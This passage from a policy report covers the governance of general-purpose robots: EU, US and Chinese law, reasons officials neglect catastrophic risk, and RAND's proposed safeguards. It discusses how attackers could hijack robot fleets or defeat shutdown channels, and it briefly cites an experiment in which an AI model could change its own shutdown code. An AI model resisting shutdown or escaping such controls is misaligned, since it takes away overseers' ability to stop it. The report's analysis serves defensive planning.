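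The US still appears to have no national robotics strategy, although Boston Dynamics has called for one since 2023. Malchano named eight countries with some form of strategy, including China, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Bills in both chambers of Congress would set up a commission as a step towards a US strategy. The Senate version, introduced on 4 June, would have the commission study whether the US is competitive and how it could stay ahead of China, according to Ripon Advance's *Young unveils bipartisan robotics bill to develop U.S. leadership strategy* (2026). Based on that summary, the commission could consider catastrophe but would not be required to.

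### European product-safety law

The European Union regulates robots mainly as machines that might injure someone. Its Machinery Regulation, passed in 2023 and due to apply from January 2027, covers matters such as materials, emergency stops and the danger of getting trapped inside a machine. Perlo and colleagues point out that it also covers machines with "self-evolving behaviour", and that outside evaluators help check whether machines comply.

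Parts of this regulation might help prevent larger disasters. Under one rule, a robot may not act beyond its "defined task and movement space". An inspector can easily check this for a welding arm, but checking it for a general-purpose robot is much harder because the robot's main attraction is that it will attempt whatever its owner asks.

Another rule requires that people be able to correct a machine at all times. Perlo and colleagues ask whether this means stepping in while the machine is moving, sending a software update or something else, and who should be responsible for it. The EU's Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to keep safety data for a year, and its AI Act requires them to keep it for at least six months. Perlo and colleagues call these rules contradictory, but a manufacturer that kept the data for a year would satisfy both.

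The AI Act, which the EU passed in 2024, can apply to a robot through the robot's safety functions. For example, the Act as originally passed treats AI that detects people near a machine as high-risk if the machine needs an outside assessment. The National Law Review reported that amendments in force since July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk AI to December 2027 and August 2028.

Separate duties in the AI Act apply to developers of the most powerful general-purpose AI models. These developers have to assess "systemic" risks, and the EU's code of practice for them names loss of control as one. This is probably the closest that European law comes to addressing an AI catastrophe, but most robot foundation models are too small for it. The Act presumes systemic risk when training a model takes more than 10²⁵ operations. A common rule of thumb estimates the number of operations as

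*C* = 6 × *N* × *D*

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens in the training data. π0.7 has about 5 billion parameters, so a model of its size would reach the threshold only with

*D* = 10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 5 × 10⁹) ≈ 330 trillion tokens

which is far more than developers normally use for such a small model. The European Commission can also apply the duties to smaller models if it considers them dangerous enough. A leading chatbot model would still fall under the rules if somebody used it to control a robot.

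The EU has a broader law against hijacking than the American ban. Its Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 will require manufacturers of most connected products, wherever they make them, to design for security and fix known flaws. The main duties begin in December 2027, but since September 2026 manufacturers have had to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting. Carmakers already face comparable duties in Europe under UN Regulation 155 on vehicle cybersecurity. Governments can evidently write rules against hijacking when a type of machine is common enough.

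### China's industrial policy

China has made robotics a very high-priority industry. Malchano's testimony describes this policy in detail and cites Chinese government documents, though his company competes with Chinese robot makers. The documents include a 2021 five-year plan for robotics, a January 2023 plan to spread robots into more sectors, and guidelines on humanoids from later that year. China's latest national five-year plan, published in March 2026, includes robots in its chapters on manufacturing, elderly care and national security, among others.

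Chinese provinces and cities compete to subsidise robot makers. Fenkell adds that China has seven centres for labelling AI data, and warehouses where robots work up to 17 hours a day just to produce training data. In November 2025 the country's planning agency warned that more than 150 Chinese companies were developing humanoids and that many of the products were too similar. The agency was worried about an investment bubble, not about what so many robots might do.

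Chinese officials have also worked quickly on standards. In November 2025 the industry ministry set up a committee on humanoids, with the heads of Unitree and AgiBot as co-chairs. About three months later the committee, working with 120 research institutions, published a six-part national framework of standards that covers the industry from components to finished robots. Common standards can make robots safer, but they can also lead companies to use the same parts and software, and so to share flaws. It is a little worrying that one co-chair runs Unitree, whose robots have the best-known flaws.

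### Injuries, jobs and war

International safety standards deal mostly with preventing robots from injuring people nearby. ISO 10218, revised in 2025, covers industrial robots, and ISO 13482 covers service robots. Humanoids don't fit easily into either standard. An emergency stop usually cuts the power, which may make a humanoid fall on someone nearby.

In 2025 ISO began work on ISO 25785-1, a standard for industrial robots that must actively balance to stay upright. An ISO standard often takes about three years, so this one may not appear until 2028. By then, if recent forecasts are right, manufacturers could be shipping hundreds of thousands of humanoids a year. Companies don't have to follow ISO standards unless a law or a customer requires it.

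Governments mostly rely on laws older than modern AI to deal with job losses. The US WARN Act requires larger employers to give 60 days' notice of mass layoffs, and Britain's Employment Rights Act of 1996 gives workers some protection. Perlo and colleagues consider both of limited use against technological unemployment. These laws make most sense if people who lose their jobs can find others, which might not be true if robots could do nearly all physical work.

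Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, under a UN convention on weapons that cause excessive harm. Decisions there require consensus, so any country can block an agreement. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 to hold additional talks in New York. The negotiators in Geneva were due to report to a review conference in November 2026, but they had not agreed on a treaty in the twelve years before it.

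Individual countries are regulating these weapons and developing them at the same time. A US Senate panel has approved rules on them, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), though a panel's approval does not make a law. Malchano cited reports that Chinese forces took robot dogs armed with machine guns to a joint exercise in Cambodia. India's defence research agency has tested prototypes of a military humanoid, as Kumar (2026) reports in *US flags China's humanoid robot surge. Why is Washington worried?*

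Even a strong treaty would do little to stop a ruler from using robots against his own people. The Geneva convention applies to wars, including civil wars, but not to ordinary policing. A general-purpose robot that guards prisoners or breaks up a strike might not carry a weapon.

### Separate efforts on advanced AI

In autumn 2026 politicians discussed catastrophe from AI more openly than before, but they hardly connected it with robots. The clearest example is a September letter to DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI from Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China. He wrote that neither the United States nor China would win "if humans lose control of this technology". IANS's detailed report on the letter, *US lawmaker warns of catastrophic AI risks* (2026), doesn't mention robots. It lists the five subjects he asked about: AI that improves itself, artificial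 general intelligence and superintelligence, emergency "kill switches", model testing, and international verification.

Khanna also asked the director of national intelligence to assess whether the US could respond if people lost control of an advanced AI system. His letters are requests from one member of Congress, and the Chinese companies had already ignored an earlier request. But the letters show that a senior American politician accepts that the risk is real.

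The White House accord of 29 September went further in that six large AI companies signed it, but it is voluntary. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. None of these is specific to robots. Two of the signatories, Google and Nvidia, also develop robot foundation models, which their auditors could examine if the companies let them.

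A few days earlier, the US had announced a dialogue with China on advanced AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Reports of the announcement don't single out robots. The channel would presumably cover an attack by hijacked robots in several countries, but the two governments would have to agree on that beforehand. China has also recognised the broader danger, at least on paper, in an AI safety framework from September 2025 that discusses loss of human control.

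### How far each government has got

The table groups the main measures by purpose and shows the furthest stage each government seems to have reached. The entries are judgements, and there is less evidence on China than on the US and the EU.

| Purpose | United States | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace safety | Action: general safety law and voluntary robot standards | Action: Machinery Regulation | Action: national standards |
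| Trade and industry | Action: limits on foreign models; trade talks under way | Action: research funding | Action: national plans and subsidies |
| Espionage and sabotage | Action: ban on new foreign models | Action: cybersecurity law, mostly from late 2027 | Action: general data-security law |
| Jobs | Accepted: few measures meant for robots | Accepted: general employment law | Unclear |
| War | Priority: develops autonomous weapons and has some rules for them | Mostly left to member states | Priority: develops military robots |
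| Catastrophe involving robots | Known in part | Accepted for AI models, apparently not for robots | Accepted for AI in general, apparently not for robots |

Governments have made more progress on hijacking than on any other way robots could cause a catastrophe. The US has acted against hijacking, but its aim was to protect secrets, factories and privacy, and it has acted only where foreign robots are involved. No government seems to have prepared for an attack on robots in many countries at once.

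The US and China have given priority to making more robots, which would bring an industrial explosion closer if one is possible at all. Perlo and colleagues write that policymakers have yet to address whether robots should be allowed to build other robots. They also found a significant lack of rules on the concentration of power, whether it comes from factory robots, driverless vehicles or AI agents. Few rules are therefore meant to prevent a ruler from concentrating power by replacing soldiers and workers with robots.

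Governments have given the least attention to self-sufficient AI. Cotra suggests counting how many people AI still depends on, but no government is known to be doing this. The intelligence assessment that Khanna requested could include such a count, but only if the analysts considered who or what would keep an AI system's power stations and data centres running after people lost control of it.

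## Why catastrophe has had so little official attention

Nobody seems to have asked officials why they pay so little attention to the possibility of a catastrophe involving robots. Researchers and campaigners have suggested several reasons, but most of their evidence comes from AI in general or from other technologies. Applying it to robots takes some guesswork, because officials may find a machine they can see more or less alarming than software.

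### Interviews with officials

Nathan and Hyams (2021), in *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, came closest to asking why catastrophe has had so little official attention. They interviewed 16 people whose work covered AI or biotechnology policy. Some were civil servants for the UK government, the US Congress, the United Nations or the European Commission, and others worked for companies or civil society groups. In interviews of 30 to 80 minutes, held from late 2019 into 2020, they asked open questions about the dangers of technology over the next 50 to 100 years, how well existing policy dealt with them, and what prevented it from doing better.

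The interviewees widely doubted that governments were prepared, and several expected them to act only after a disaster. In late 2019, a few months before Covid-19 spread globally, one interviewee said they feared that the world would start to take pandemics seriously only after something had happened.

Nathan and Hyams distinguish two kinds of obstacle. Officials overlook some dangers almost by accident, because they are busy and have no familiar language for describing them. Efforts to address other dangers run into economic competition, military rivalry or the pressure of elections. A small change by one person can sometimes fix accidental neglect, though it would do much less about an arms race. An interviewee described helping a congressional staff member change a few words in a directive, which committed a significant amount of money to ethics research relevant to a catastrophic risk.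 The member of Congress neither understood the subject nor cared about it.

The sixteen interviewees can't represent all policymakers, especially since the researchers found them through existing contacts and some didn't work directly on catastrophic risks. The interviews also took place before ChatGPT existed, and none was about robots.

### The science-fiction problem

A common explanation is that the subject sounds like science fiction. Vermeer and colleagues evidently expected this reaction, since they insist that nobody needs "science fiction tropes" to see the danger. One of Nathan and Hyams's interviewees said that talk of global catastrophic risk "scares" senior leaders, and suggested the phrase "tail end risk mitigation" instead. Another hoped that in three to five years people could mention the subject to a four-star general without looking like a "doomsday prepper".

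ControlAI, a group that wants a worldwide ban on developing superintelligence, began briefing UK parliamentarians in late 2024. It asked them to sign a statement that mentions "the risk of extinction from AI" and calls for binding rules on the most powerful systems. García Martínez recalls in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that the first MPs and staff who saw the statement told the group that nobody would sign anything with the word "extinction" in it.

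They were wrong. García Martínez writes in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that about one in three of the lawmakers she had briefed by May 2025 signed. By 5 May 2026, just over 160 meetings had produced 125 signatories, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*. García Martínez says support spread faster after the first 40 or 50 signatures, because MPs found it easier to sign once colleagues they trusted had done so. She also credits deepfakes and the visible pace of AI development.

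These numbers come from the campaign, and the lawmakers who agreed to a meeting were probably more open to the subject than those who didn't. The signatories include about 46 MPs, or 7% of the House of Commons, and signing a statement takes very little effort. Two debates in the House of Lords have followed, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel has introduced a bill that ControlAI drafted. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that bills of this type very rarely become law. Still, the campaign shows that the word "extinction" doesn't put off every politician. Ahmed's *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (2026) reports that politicians in London increasingly think it should be.

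Science fiction can even help a politician make the case for regulation. *Will elected officials recognize this as a real threat?*, a page from If Anyone Builds It that accompanies a book warning about superintelligence, collects statements by American politicians. In 2025 one of them refused to vote for a ten-year halt to state AI laws because it would mean "skynet and the rise of the machines". Skynet is the AI that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. The page is a selection of statements that suit its argument, so it doesn't show how common such views are.

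Fiction has also influenced presidents. *The Rise of the Futurists* (Montgomery and Nelson, 2020) reports that Ronald Reagan asked about the security of America's nuclear command system after watching the film *WarGames*. Bill Clinton increased spending on defence against biological weapons after reading *The Cobra Event*, a novel with a biologically implausible premise.

By 2026, the science-fiction explanation is fairly weak for AI in general, but it could still be right about robots, which look much more like the machines in films. Montgomery and Nelson found that news articles about autonomous weapons tend to carry pictures of humanoids, often with glowing red eyes, or stock photographs of the wrong kind of drone. No campaign like ControlAI's has tested the explanation for robots, and ControlAI's statement doesn't mention them. The nearest thing to evidence is García Martínez's joke that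 one robot doing a backflip gives people a better feel for what is coming than any polished pitch. If she is right, robots may be easier to take seriously than software.

### Experts who avoid the subject

Robotics experts' reluctance to discuss the subject publicly may have contributed to the lack of attention. A journalist tried to interview leading figures about a robot takeover for *Scientists Are Afraid To Talk About The Robot Apocalypse*, an undated Business Insider article probably from the mid-2010s. Four declined, and a fifth, who didn't want to be named, said that people in the field feared for their credibility and thought others had already explained the topic well enough.

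This is one of the few pieces of evidence specifically about robots, but it is an anecdote about five people. Some of the four may have thought the question was silly. Others spoke on the record, including Frank Tobe, the publisher of a robotics trade publication, who wanted limits on what future robots could do. The law professor Ryan Calo suggested watching for robots that became more multipurpose and more aware of their surroundings, which fairly describes what developers are now trying to build. Jorge Heraud, another interviewee, expected no cause for worry "for a long while".

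Such reluctance may help explain why the literature is so small. It is a weaker explanation for why officials still give the risk little attention, because RAND and several groups of robotics researchers have now published their concerns.

### Elections and lack of time

Politicians get little credit for preventing a disaster that might never have happened, particularly one that would have come after the next election. A senior epidemiologist told Nathan and Hyams that public health agencies struggle to get steady funding because governments treat each emergency as an unpredictable event. An international civil servant said that people like him respond to the 24-hour news cycle, instructions from member states, and rival agencies that might get a bigger budget. A robot catastrophe is even harder to budget for than a pandemic because it has no precedent.

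Lack of time may matter as much as elections do. Another of Nathan and Hyams's interviewees compared lawmakers to "single parents with three jobs", who can think only about the next thing. García Martínez found similar pressures in Britain, where MPs typically had three to five staff, many of whom spent most of their time on constituency work. Around 80% to 85% of the parliamentarians she met were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using chatbots for simple tasks.

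The House of Lords makes it possible to separate the two explanations a little, because its members never stand for election. If elections were the main obstacle, peers should have been much more willing than MPs to sign the statement. The signatories at Westminster were split almost equally between the two houses. García Martínez reports that 42% of her first briefings were with MPs and 35% with peers. If those shares applied to all 160 or so meetings, the signing rates would be roughly

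MPs: 46 ÷ 67 ≈ 69%

peers: 47 ÷ 56 ≈ 84%

So peers may have been somewhat more willing to sign, but most of the MPs who heard the argument also signed. The calculation is rough, because some of the meetings may have been follow-ups, and the people who agreed to meet weren't typical of either house. Elections would probably matter more in a vote on a law that cost voters money.

Uncertainty also leads officials to treat a small chance as no chance. Montgomery and Nelson cite the attacks of 11 September 2001. US agencies had received warnings that somebody might use aircraft as weapons, but they considered this very unlikely and didn't act.

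### The cost of limits

Governments that want the economic benefits of robots have a reason not to look too hard for dangers. Vermeer and colleagues point out that the abilities that make a robot useful also make it dangerous in the wrong hands. They conclude that there are few, if any, broad "no regrets" limits on what robots can do, meaning limits that wouldn't harm a country's competitiveness. The director of a nongovernmental organisation told Nathan and Hyams that rules in one country may just encourage companies to move to another.

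Companies also try to influence government directly. García Martínez quotes a count of 299 federal lobbyists working for Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon in 2024. She adds that technology companies and investors were putting up to $200 million into two political funds before the 2026 US elections. Neither figure is a good measure of efforts to influence robot policy, because these lobbyists deal with many other subjects and the count leaves out the main manufacturers of humanoids.

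The cost of limits helps explain why governments haven't restricted general-purpose robots, but it is a weaker explanation for why they haven't studied them. Asking an agency to study how an attack on a large fleet might unfold would cost very little, and no company would have to change its products. The US has also been willing to limit robots when the limits fell on foreign manufacturers. Its ban on new foreign models deprives American buyers of some cheap machines, but it protects American manufacturers, so it is a much easier decision than a rule that would slow them down.

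### Divided responsibility and governance lag

A general-purpose robot is a machine, a radio device, a computer on a network and possibly a replacement for a worker. Different agencies deal with each of these, and none is responsible for assessing what millions of robots could do together. The most important US rule on foreign robots came from the regulator of communications equipment.

Even when somebody takes responsibility, the people who control the money may not understand the request. One of Nathan and Hyams's interviewees said that when a health ministry asks the treasury for money for "preparedness", the treasury asks what return it will get, and there is no standard definition of preparedness to put in a budget. The same would presumably be true of preparing for hijacked robots, but no study has looked at how agencies divide responsibility for them.

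Liu, who directs research on AI-controlled robots at an institute in Shenzhen, argues that governance lag is the biggest risk from such robots. He means the delay between a measurable change in how people use robots and a response from public institutions that can deal with the consequences. He cites an older idea, the Collingridge dilemma, that a technology is easiest to shape before anyone knows its effects and hard to change once they are clear.

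He divides the lag into three parts, each of which works like a stopwatch.

| Lag | The clock starts when | The clock stops when |
|---|---|---|
| Observational | Companies put robots to work | Reliable data show where the robots are and which tasks they have changed |
| Institutional | Somebody verifies a sign of trouble | A government changes an enforceable duty, opens a formal review or releases money |
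| Distributive | Pay, working hours or regional employment measurably change | Help reaches the people affected |

A speech or an early consultation doesn't count as a response when measuring how long a government takes to act. Liu also wants to know how many of the robots in use a response covers, since a government could respond quickly to the few it knew about and miss the rest.

Liu explains how to measure the lags but doesn't measure any of them, and most of the data he would need don't exist. Official figures on robot density, for example, don't show which tasks robots have taken over. He therefore argues, but hasn't shown, that governance lag is the biggest risk. He calls the lag a "risk multiplier" because it lets other harms grow before anyone deals with them. By harms he mainly means lost work and the concentration of profits and market power, and he doesn't discuss a worldwide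 catastrophe.

His method can still be tried on fleet hijacking. The US banned new foreign models ten months after Unitree's flaws were disclosed, which is a short institutional lag, but the ban had gaps, so its coverage was poor.

The method works less well for the other three arguments about catastrophe, because nothing has happened yet from which to measure a delay. A government that was ignoring a real danger would have the same record as one that was sensibly waiting for evidence. Anyone who says that governments are late must first show that there is something for them to respond to.

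### Jobs and China

Most public debate about robots is about jobs, as Liu observes, and most of the recent discussion in Congress has been about China. Politicians have limited time, so these subjects may leave them little time to consider catastrophe.

Very different concerns about AI compete for lawmakers' attention, as a congressional discussion in April 2026 showed. According to Office of Rep. Min's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), the meeting "took a turn toward the existential". But one member worried about federal employees putting sensitive data into chatbots, and another asked about AI-made pornography that uses a real person's likeness. A third, John McGuire, worried that an AI system might stop American forces from taking lethal action because it judged the action immoral. This is almost the opposite of the fear that a ruler could use robot soldiers because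 they would never refuse an order.

But concern about China has also helped. It is the main reason American politicians have discussed hijacked robots at all, and it is hard to imagine the US acting so quickly against a company from a friendly country. Some politicians also connect the rivalry with the danger of losing control. If Anyone Builds It quotes one who said that the race to be first in AI might be "the race to be the first to lose control".

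The focus on China probably has more effect on which dangers politicians notice than on whether they notice any. It draws their attention to who made a robot, but a misaligned AI could use robots made in any country, and an American president who wanted to rule by force would presumably prefer American ones.

### Neglect by AI-safety researchers

Politicians learn about catastrophic risks partly from outside groups, and those groups have mostly talked about software. According to *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026), ControlAI had briefed 279 lawmakers and more than 90 US congressional offices on superintelligence by March 2026. No group is known to have briefed lawmakers about robots on a similar scale.

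The Physical AI Safety Institute calls robots a "blind spot" in AI safety research. It says companies have raised $18.7 billion for general-purpose robots, while dedicated funding for safety research on the AI models that control them, to its knowledge, "rounds to zero". The Institute has a stake in this claim, because it was launching as a nonprofit with a small first grant and asked for donations in the same post. It gives no breakdown of what it counted as safety funding.

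The claim could be true without meaning very much, because anything under $50 million rounds to zero when a total is given to the nearest $100 million, as $18.7 billion is. Fifty million dollars could pay 200 researchers $250,000 each for a year. The Institute acknowledges that engineers have worked on the safety of single-task robots for decades, and the many experiments published in 2026 show that some researchers study the safety of general-purpose robots too. Robot companies may also spend money on safety without reporting it. The Institute is probably right that safety research on general-purpose robots is tiny compared with the investment in building them, but nobody has measured the gap properly.

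Robot safety is neglected partly for practical reasons. A researcher can often start studying a chatbot with an internet connection and an ordinary graphics card, whereas robot research typically needs a lot of computing power and either a robot or a good simulator. Few university groups have both, and those that do mostly try to make robots more capable. Young researchers also have no established training programme for robot safety like the ones for language models.

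AI-safety researchers may have a good reason to put software first. If AI learns to do robotics research by itself before capable robots arrive, it will design the robots, so making that AI safe is more urgent. The Institute accepts in a footnote that its case for separate research assumes skilled robots could come first. Researchers who expect software to come first disagree with the Institute about the future and aren't simply overlooking robots.

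The Institute says it understands that research on governing these robots is also very neglected. RAND's work is a partial exception. The RAND initiative that produced the paper by Vermeer and colleagues receives gifts from Open Philanthropy, Jaan Tallinn and other donors who support AI-safety work, though RAND says donors do not influence its findings. So people who worry about AI have helped pay for the main policy paper on robot catastrophe, even if few of them work on robots.

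### The case for paying little attention

All these explanations assume that governments should pay more attention, but governments may be right not to. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025), a commentary from the Washington think tank, says that policymakers tend to dismiss talk of human extinction as speculative and that, for now, this is "all to the good". Officials and researchers have limited time and money, and AI already causes harms they could reduce today. The commentary accepts that misaligned AI could eventually be very dangerous, but argues that there is still plenty of time and that work on the faults of today's models may help with later ones.

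Part of this argument is weaker now than when Brookings made it. Brookings relied on signs that AI progress was slowing, and wrote that there was no evidence of AI agents coming close to doing AI research even as well as an ordinary technician. In September 2026 OpenAI said that, by its own measurements, it had a system that could do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Brookings discloses that Meta, which develops AI, is a donor.

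The argument has held up better for robots. Brookings cites a report by an association of AI researchers that lists interaction with the real world among the weaknesses of current AI, and robots still fail at many long household tasks. General-purpose robots are also rare, and a company can't build millions of them unnoticed, so governments should get some warning. In the meantime, ordinary work on cybersecurity and product safety would reduce the danger of hijacking even if no official thought about catastrophe. Vermeer and colleagues themselves believe the benefits of robots will probably outweigh the risks in most settings.

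There is also a good argument that attention can do harm. In a 2020 Brookings paper, Montgomery and Nelson warn about policy that relies on imagined futures. When officials can't estimate how likely something is, they often concentrate on how bad it would be, and a frightening story can then make them forget about probability altogether. Detailed stories are especially misleading, because each extra detail makes a story feel more realistic but less likely to come true exactly as told.

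They give an example from RAND's own history. In 1960, 90% of its nuclear war scenarios assumed a surprise attack on the United States, even though such an attack was very unlikely. Planning for one encouraged governments to keep nuclear weapons ready to launch at short notice, which made an accidental war more likely. They also criticise the "one percent doctrine" that preceded the invasion of Iraq, under which American officials were supposed to treat a 1% chance of a threat as a certainty.

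Planning for a robot catastrophe could go wrong in a similar way. A government afraid of hijacked fleets might demand a single switch that could turn off every robot in the country. If robots had taken over essential work by then, an attacker who gained control of the switch could use it to cause the disaster it was meant to prevent.

The arguments about catastrophe also depend on several things all being true. RAND's argument about hijacking has four premises. If each had a 50% chance of being true and they were independent, the chance of all four would be

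0.5⁴ ≈ 6%

These numbers are only an illustration, but they show how an argument can seem plausible at every step and still have an unlikely conclusion. But 6% would be a high chance of an attack that could kill thousands of people, and governments prepare for much less likely events. The premises also aren't independent. Better AI would make robots more capable and make it easier to hack them, so if one premise were true, some of the others would become more likely.

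Montgomery and Nelson think unlikely disasters are worth considering. They praise Dark Winter, a 2001 exercise about a smallpox attack, which revealed that hospitals had no spare capacity and that state and federal officials would come into conflict. Those lessons were useful whether or not anyone ever used smallpox as a weapon. Montgomery and Nelson also count an AI deliberately seizing power among the likelier dangers that sillier stories draw attention away from. They recommend using several scenarios, some of them ordinary, involving people who know the technology, and staying close to what already exists.

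By that standard, fleet hijacking deserves more official attention than it gets, because the security flaws are real and preparing for an attack on one manufacturer's robots would be useful even if nothing worse happened. Giving self-sufficient AI and an industrial explosion a low priority is reasonable for now, since both depend on robots far better than today's. But they still deserve some attention, because waiting for evidence only makes sense if somebody is collecting it.

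## What early planning has been proposed

Anyone planning for general-purpose robots faces the Collingridge dilemma, which the British academic David Collingridge described in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. By the time people know what harm a technology does, companies and customers have built so much around it that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was the car. An early British royal commission thought the car's most serious problem was the dust it raised from untarred roads.

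General-purpose robots are still easy to change, so their makers can build in security from the start. Vermeer and colleagues at RAND contrast them with older industrial systems, where engineers often added network connections to designs that had never needed protection from hackers. The RAND team therefore wants planning to begin before a disaster or a near miss.

Collingridge recommended that governments make choices that are easy to reverse if they turn out to be wrong, rather than try harder to predict the future. Reversibility is a good test for plans about robots, since many of these plans guard against events that may never happen.

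### RAND's three layers

RAND's plan has three layers, which Vermeer and colleagues draw as a pyramid with safe design at the base. A robot should be able to work safely around people and other robots, and a fault should reduce its abilities gradually instead of making it dangerous. A robot that can no longer do its job should go somewhere harmless, such as the corner of a room or the side of a road, and wait. People should also monitor hazardous work at crucial moments.

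The middle layer is security. Physical protection should stop anyone from disabling a robot's safety features, attaching dangerous equipment or accessing its control computer. Cybersecurity should keep out remote attackers, including future ones who use AGI.

Law is at the top, partly because safe design depends on manufacturers being willing to cooperate. Legal tools include liability for manufacturers, compulsory standards, rules about how people use robots, and bans on the most dangerous combinations of abilities. For example, a government could forbid civilian robots to carry weapons, keep robots away from especially vulnerable sites, or ban operations that make, assemble and deliver hazardous materials with no people involved.

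Vermeer and colleagues want dedicated institutions to do this work, and they cite the US agencies that regulate flying, investigate accidents and screen passengers. These agencies are good models for dividing the work but poor examples of acting early. Congress created the Federal Aviation Agency in 1958, two years after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, and created the passenger-screening agency after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

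### Matching a robot's abilities to its setting

RAND's proposed limits depend on what a robot can do and where it works. A robot vacuum needs hardly any rules in a home or office. It might need more on a military base, and it shouldn't be in a command centre or the Oval Office, because the labour it saves there isn't worth the risk of spying. Vermeer and colleagues would ban only a few combinations of capabilities throughout civilian life, such as a robot that has weapons, general physical skills and AGI.

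They also borrow the cybersecurity principle of least functionality, under which a machine should have only the abilities its task requires. For example, a robot that never has to pick anything up should have no hands. Designers would choose the speed, strength, sensors and computing power for the job, and regulators would ask them to justify anything extra. The principle still works after an attack succeeds, because a hijacker can't use abilities the robot doesn't have.

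A hardware limit is much better than a software limit, because a hijacker might remove the software one. But it probably costs more, since a manufacturer could otherwise build one strong body for every customer and restrict it with software. Least functionality also conflicts with the main reason to buy a general-purpose robot. A family that wants help with cooking, cleaning and carrying would have to buy several machines or do without some of that help.

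Outright bans also require people to agree that they are necessary and somebody to enforce them. Vermeer and colleagues warn that even a law-abiding company might design a robot that satisfies the wording of a ban but defeats its purpose, and that inspectors might struggle to check so many machines.

### The nine example rules

Vermeer and colleagues at RAND offer nine rules as examples and say that anyone applying them would have to weigh the trade-offs carefully. They discuss costs and weaknesses mostly in general terms, so the last three columns of the table are this report's judgements.

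| Rule | Argument it addresses | Main cost | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AGI in robot controllers | Hijacking; self-sufficient AI | Less adaptable robots | Developers dispute what counts as AGI |
| No AGI may write or download controllers without human approval and supervision | Hijacking; self-sufficient AI | Slower development | The person approving the software doesn't understand it |
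| No wireless signals except from authorised sources | Hijacking | Fewer online services | An attacker steals an authorised source's keys |
| Limits on speed, reach and strength | Hijacking | Robots can do less work | An attacker removes limits set in software |
| Software updates only at authorised wired charging stations | Hijacking | New equipment and time spent plugged in | The manufacturer's own update is malicious |
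| A secure wireless link for human controllers | Hijacking; misaligned AI | Staff to watch the robots | An attacker takes over the link |
| Receivers for signals that tell robots to keep away | Hijacking | Transmitters at every protected site | Hijacked robots ignore real signals, or fake signals misdirect other robots |
| Receivers and procedures for safe shutdown | Hijacking; misaligned AI | Interruptions to essential work | An attacker blocks the signal or sends it himself |
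| Beacons that announce a robot's location and status | Hijacking | Less privacy | A hijacked robot reports that all is well |

Robots would run narrower AI, specialised for navigation and their particular tasks, instead of AGI. An AGI could help create this software, as long as a person authorised and supervised the work. The rule is meant to prevent RAND's worst case, a robot that can continue an attack without further instructions. It would not address today's robot foundation models, which aren't AGI but often accept dangerous requests. An AGI on a distant server might also direct thousands of simpler robots if it could get past the limits on wireless signals.

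Some of RAND's ideas conflict with each other. Vermeer and colleagues would like many robots to have too little computing power to run an AGI. But a robot with a small computer may need to send its camera images to a larger model on a server, which requires a wireless link. If the law allowed the manufacturer an encrypted link, an attacker who broke into the server could reach the whole fleet. Putting more computing power in each robot would reduce that risk but let each one do more harm on its own, so regulators would have to choose which risk to accept.

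The rule on wired updates is cheaper and would help against some attacks. It would prevent a stranger from installing new software by radio, and no robot would change its software halfway through a job. But it offers only partial protection if the attacker controls the manufacturer's update system. Suppose every robot works for five hours and then charges for one, with different robots charging at different times. If a malicious update is available for *w* hours, and robots install it as soon as they are plugged in, the share that receives it is about

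(1 + *w*) ÷ 6

If robots installed updates only while charging, a faulty update available for 78 minutes, as CrowdStrike's was in 2024, would reach 38% of them. That would be a large improvement on reaching nearly every connected machine, but it could still mean hundreds of thousands of robots. An urgent security fix would reach every working robot within six hours, except those that swap their own batteries, which would have to stop work to get it.

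### Who should be able to shut robots down

A shutdown signal would be the most useful tool during an attack. RAND suggests that a malfunctioning robot's first priority should be to avoid people, its second to avoid critical infrastructure, and its third to go to a safe area and wait for repair. A drone with nowhere to land should crash where it won't kill anyone or destroy anything essential.

Attackers can target the shutdown channel itself. If robots stop whenever they lose contact with their controllers, anyone with a radio jammer can disable them. If they keep working without a signal, an attacker can jam the order to shut down. The safer choice depends on the job. A robot carrying laundry can stop, but one that helps run a water plant may need to keep going.

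Sharing control of the channel would help. Suppose one official holds the only key, with a 1% chance that an attacker steals it and a 5% chance that the official can't be reached in an emergency. If three officials held keys and any two could order a shutdown, the chance of an attacker getting enough keys would be

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.03%

and the chance that too few officials were available would fall to about 0.7%. These numbers are only an illustration, and they assume that the officials' problems are independent. Three keys on the same flawed computer system would be little better than one. It would also be sensible to have separate channels for separate regions or manufacturers, so that nobody could stop every robot in a country at once.

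The receiver should use a separate circuit that the AI model can't change, unlike the shutdown code in Palisade Research's experiment. In a humanoid, the circuit would have to make the robot sit or hold still instead of cutting the power.

### A humanoid in a care home

To see how these rules might work together, suppose a care home with 40 residents wants a humanoid robot to deliver meals, fetch linen and help people out of their chairs. RAND mentions limiting the reach and grip strength of elder-care robots so that they don't pinch people while lifting them.

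Under least functionality, the home would begin with the tasks. Meals and linen need only modest strength, but helping people to stand needs much more. If the robot takes a third of the weight of a 70-kilogram resident, it has to provide a force of about

70 × 9.8 ÷ 3 ≈ 230 newtons

A 2016 ISO specification for robots that work beside people allows a steady force of only 140 newtons against the chest. This limit is only a rough guide for lifting robots, since a good one would spread its force over a wider area, but a robot strong enough to help someone stand is strong enough to hurt them. The home could allow full strength only during a lift, but a hijacker might remove that software limit. Or it could buy a weaker robot for meals and linen and let a carer use an ordinary hoist. RAND's principle favours the hoist, though this may not help a home that wanted the robot because it was short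 of carers.

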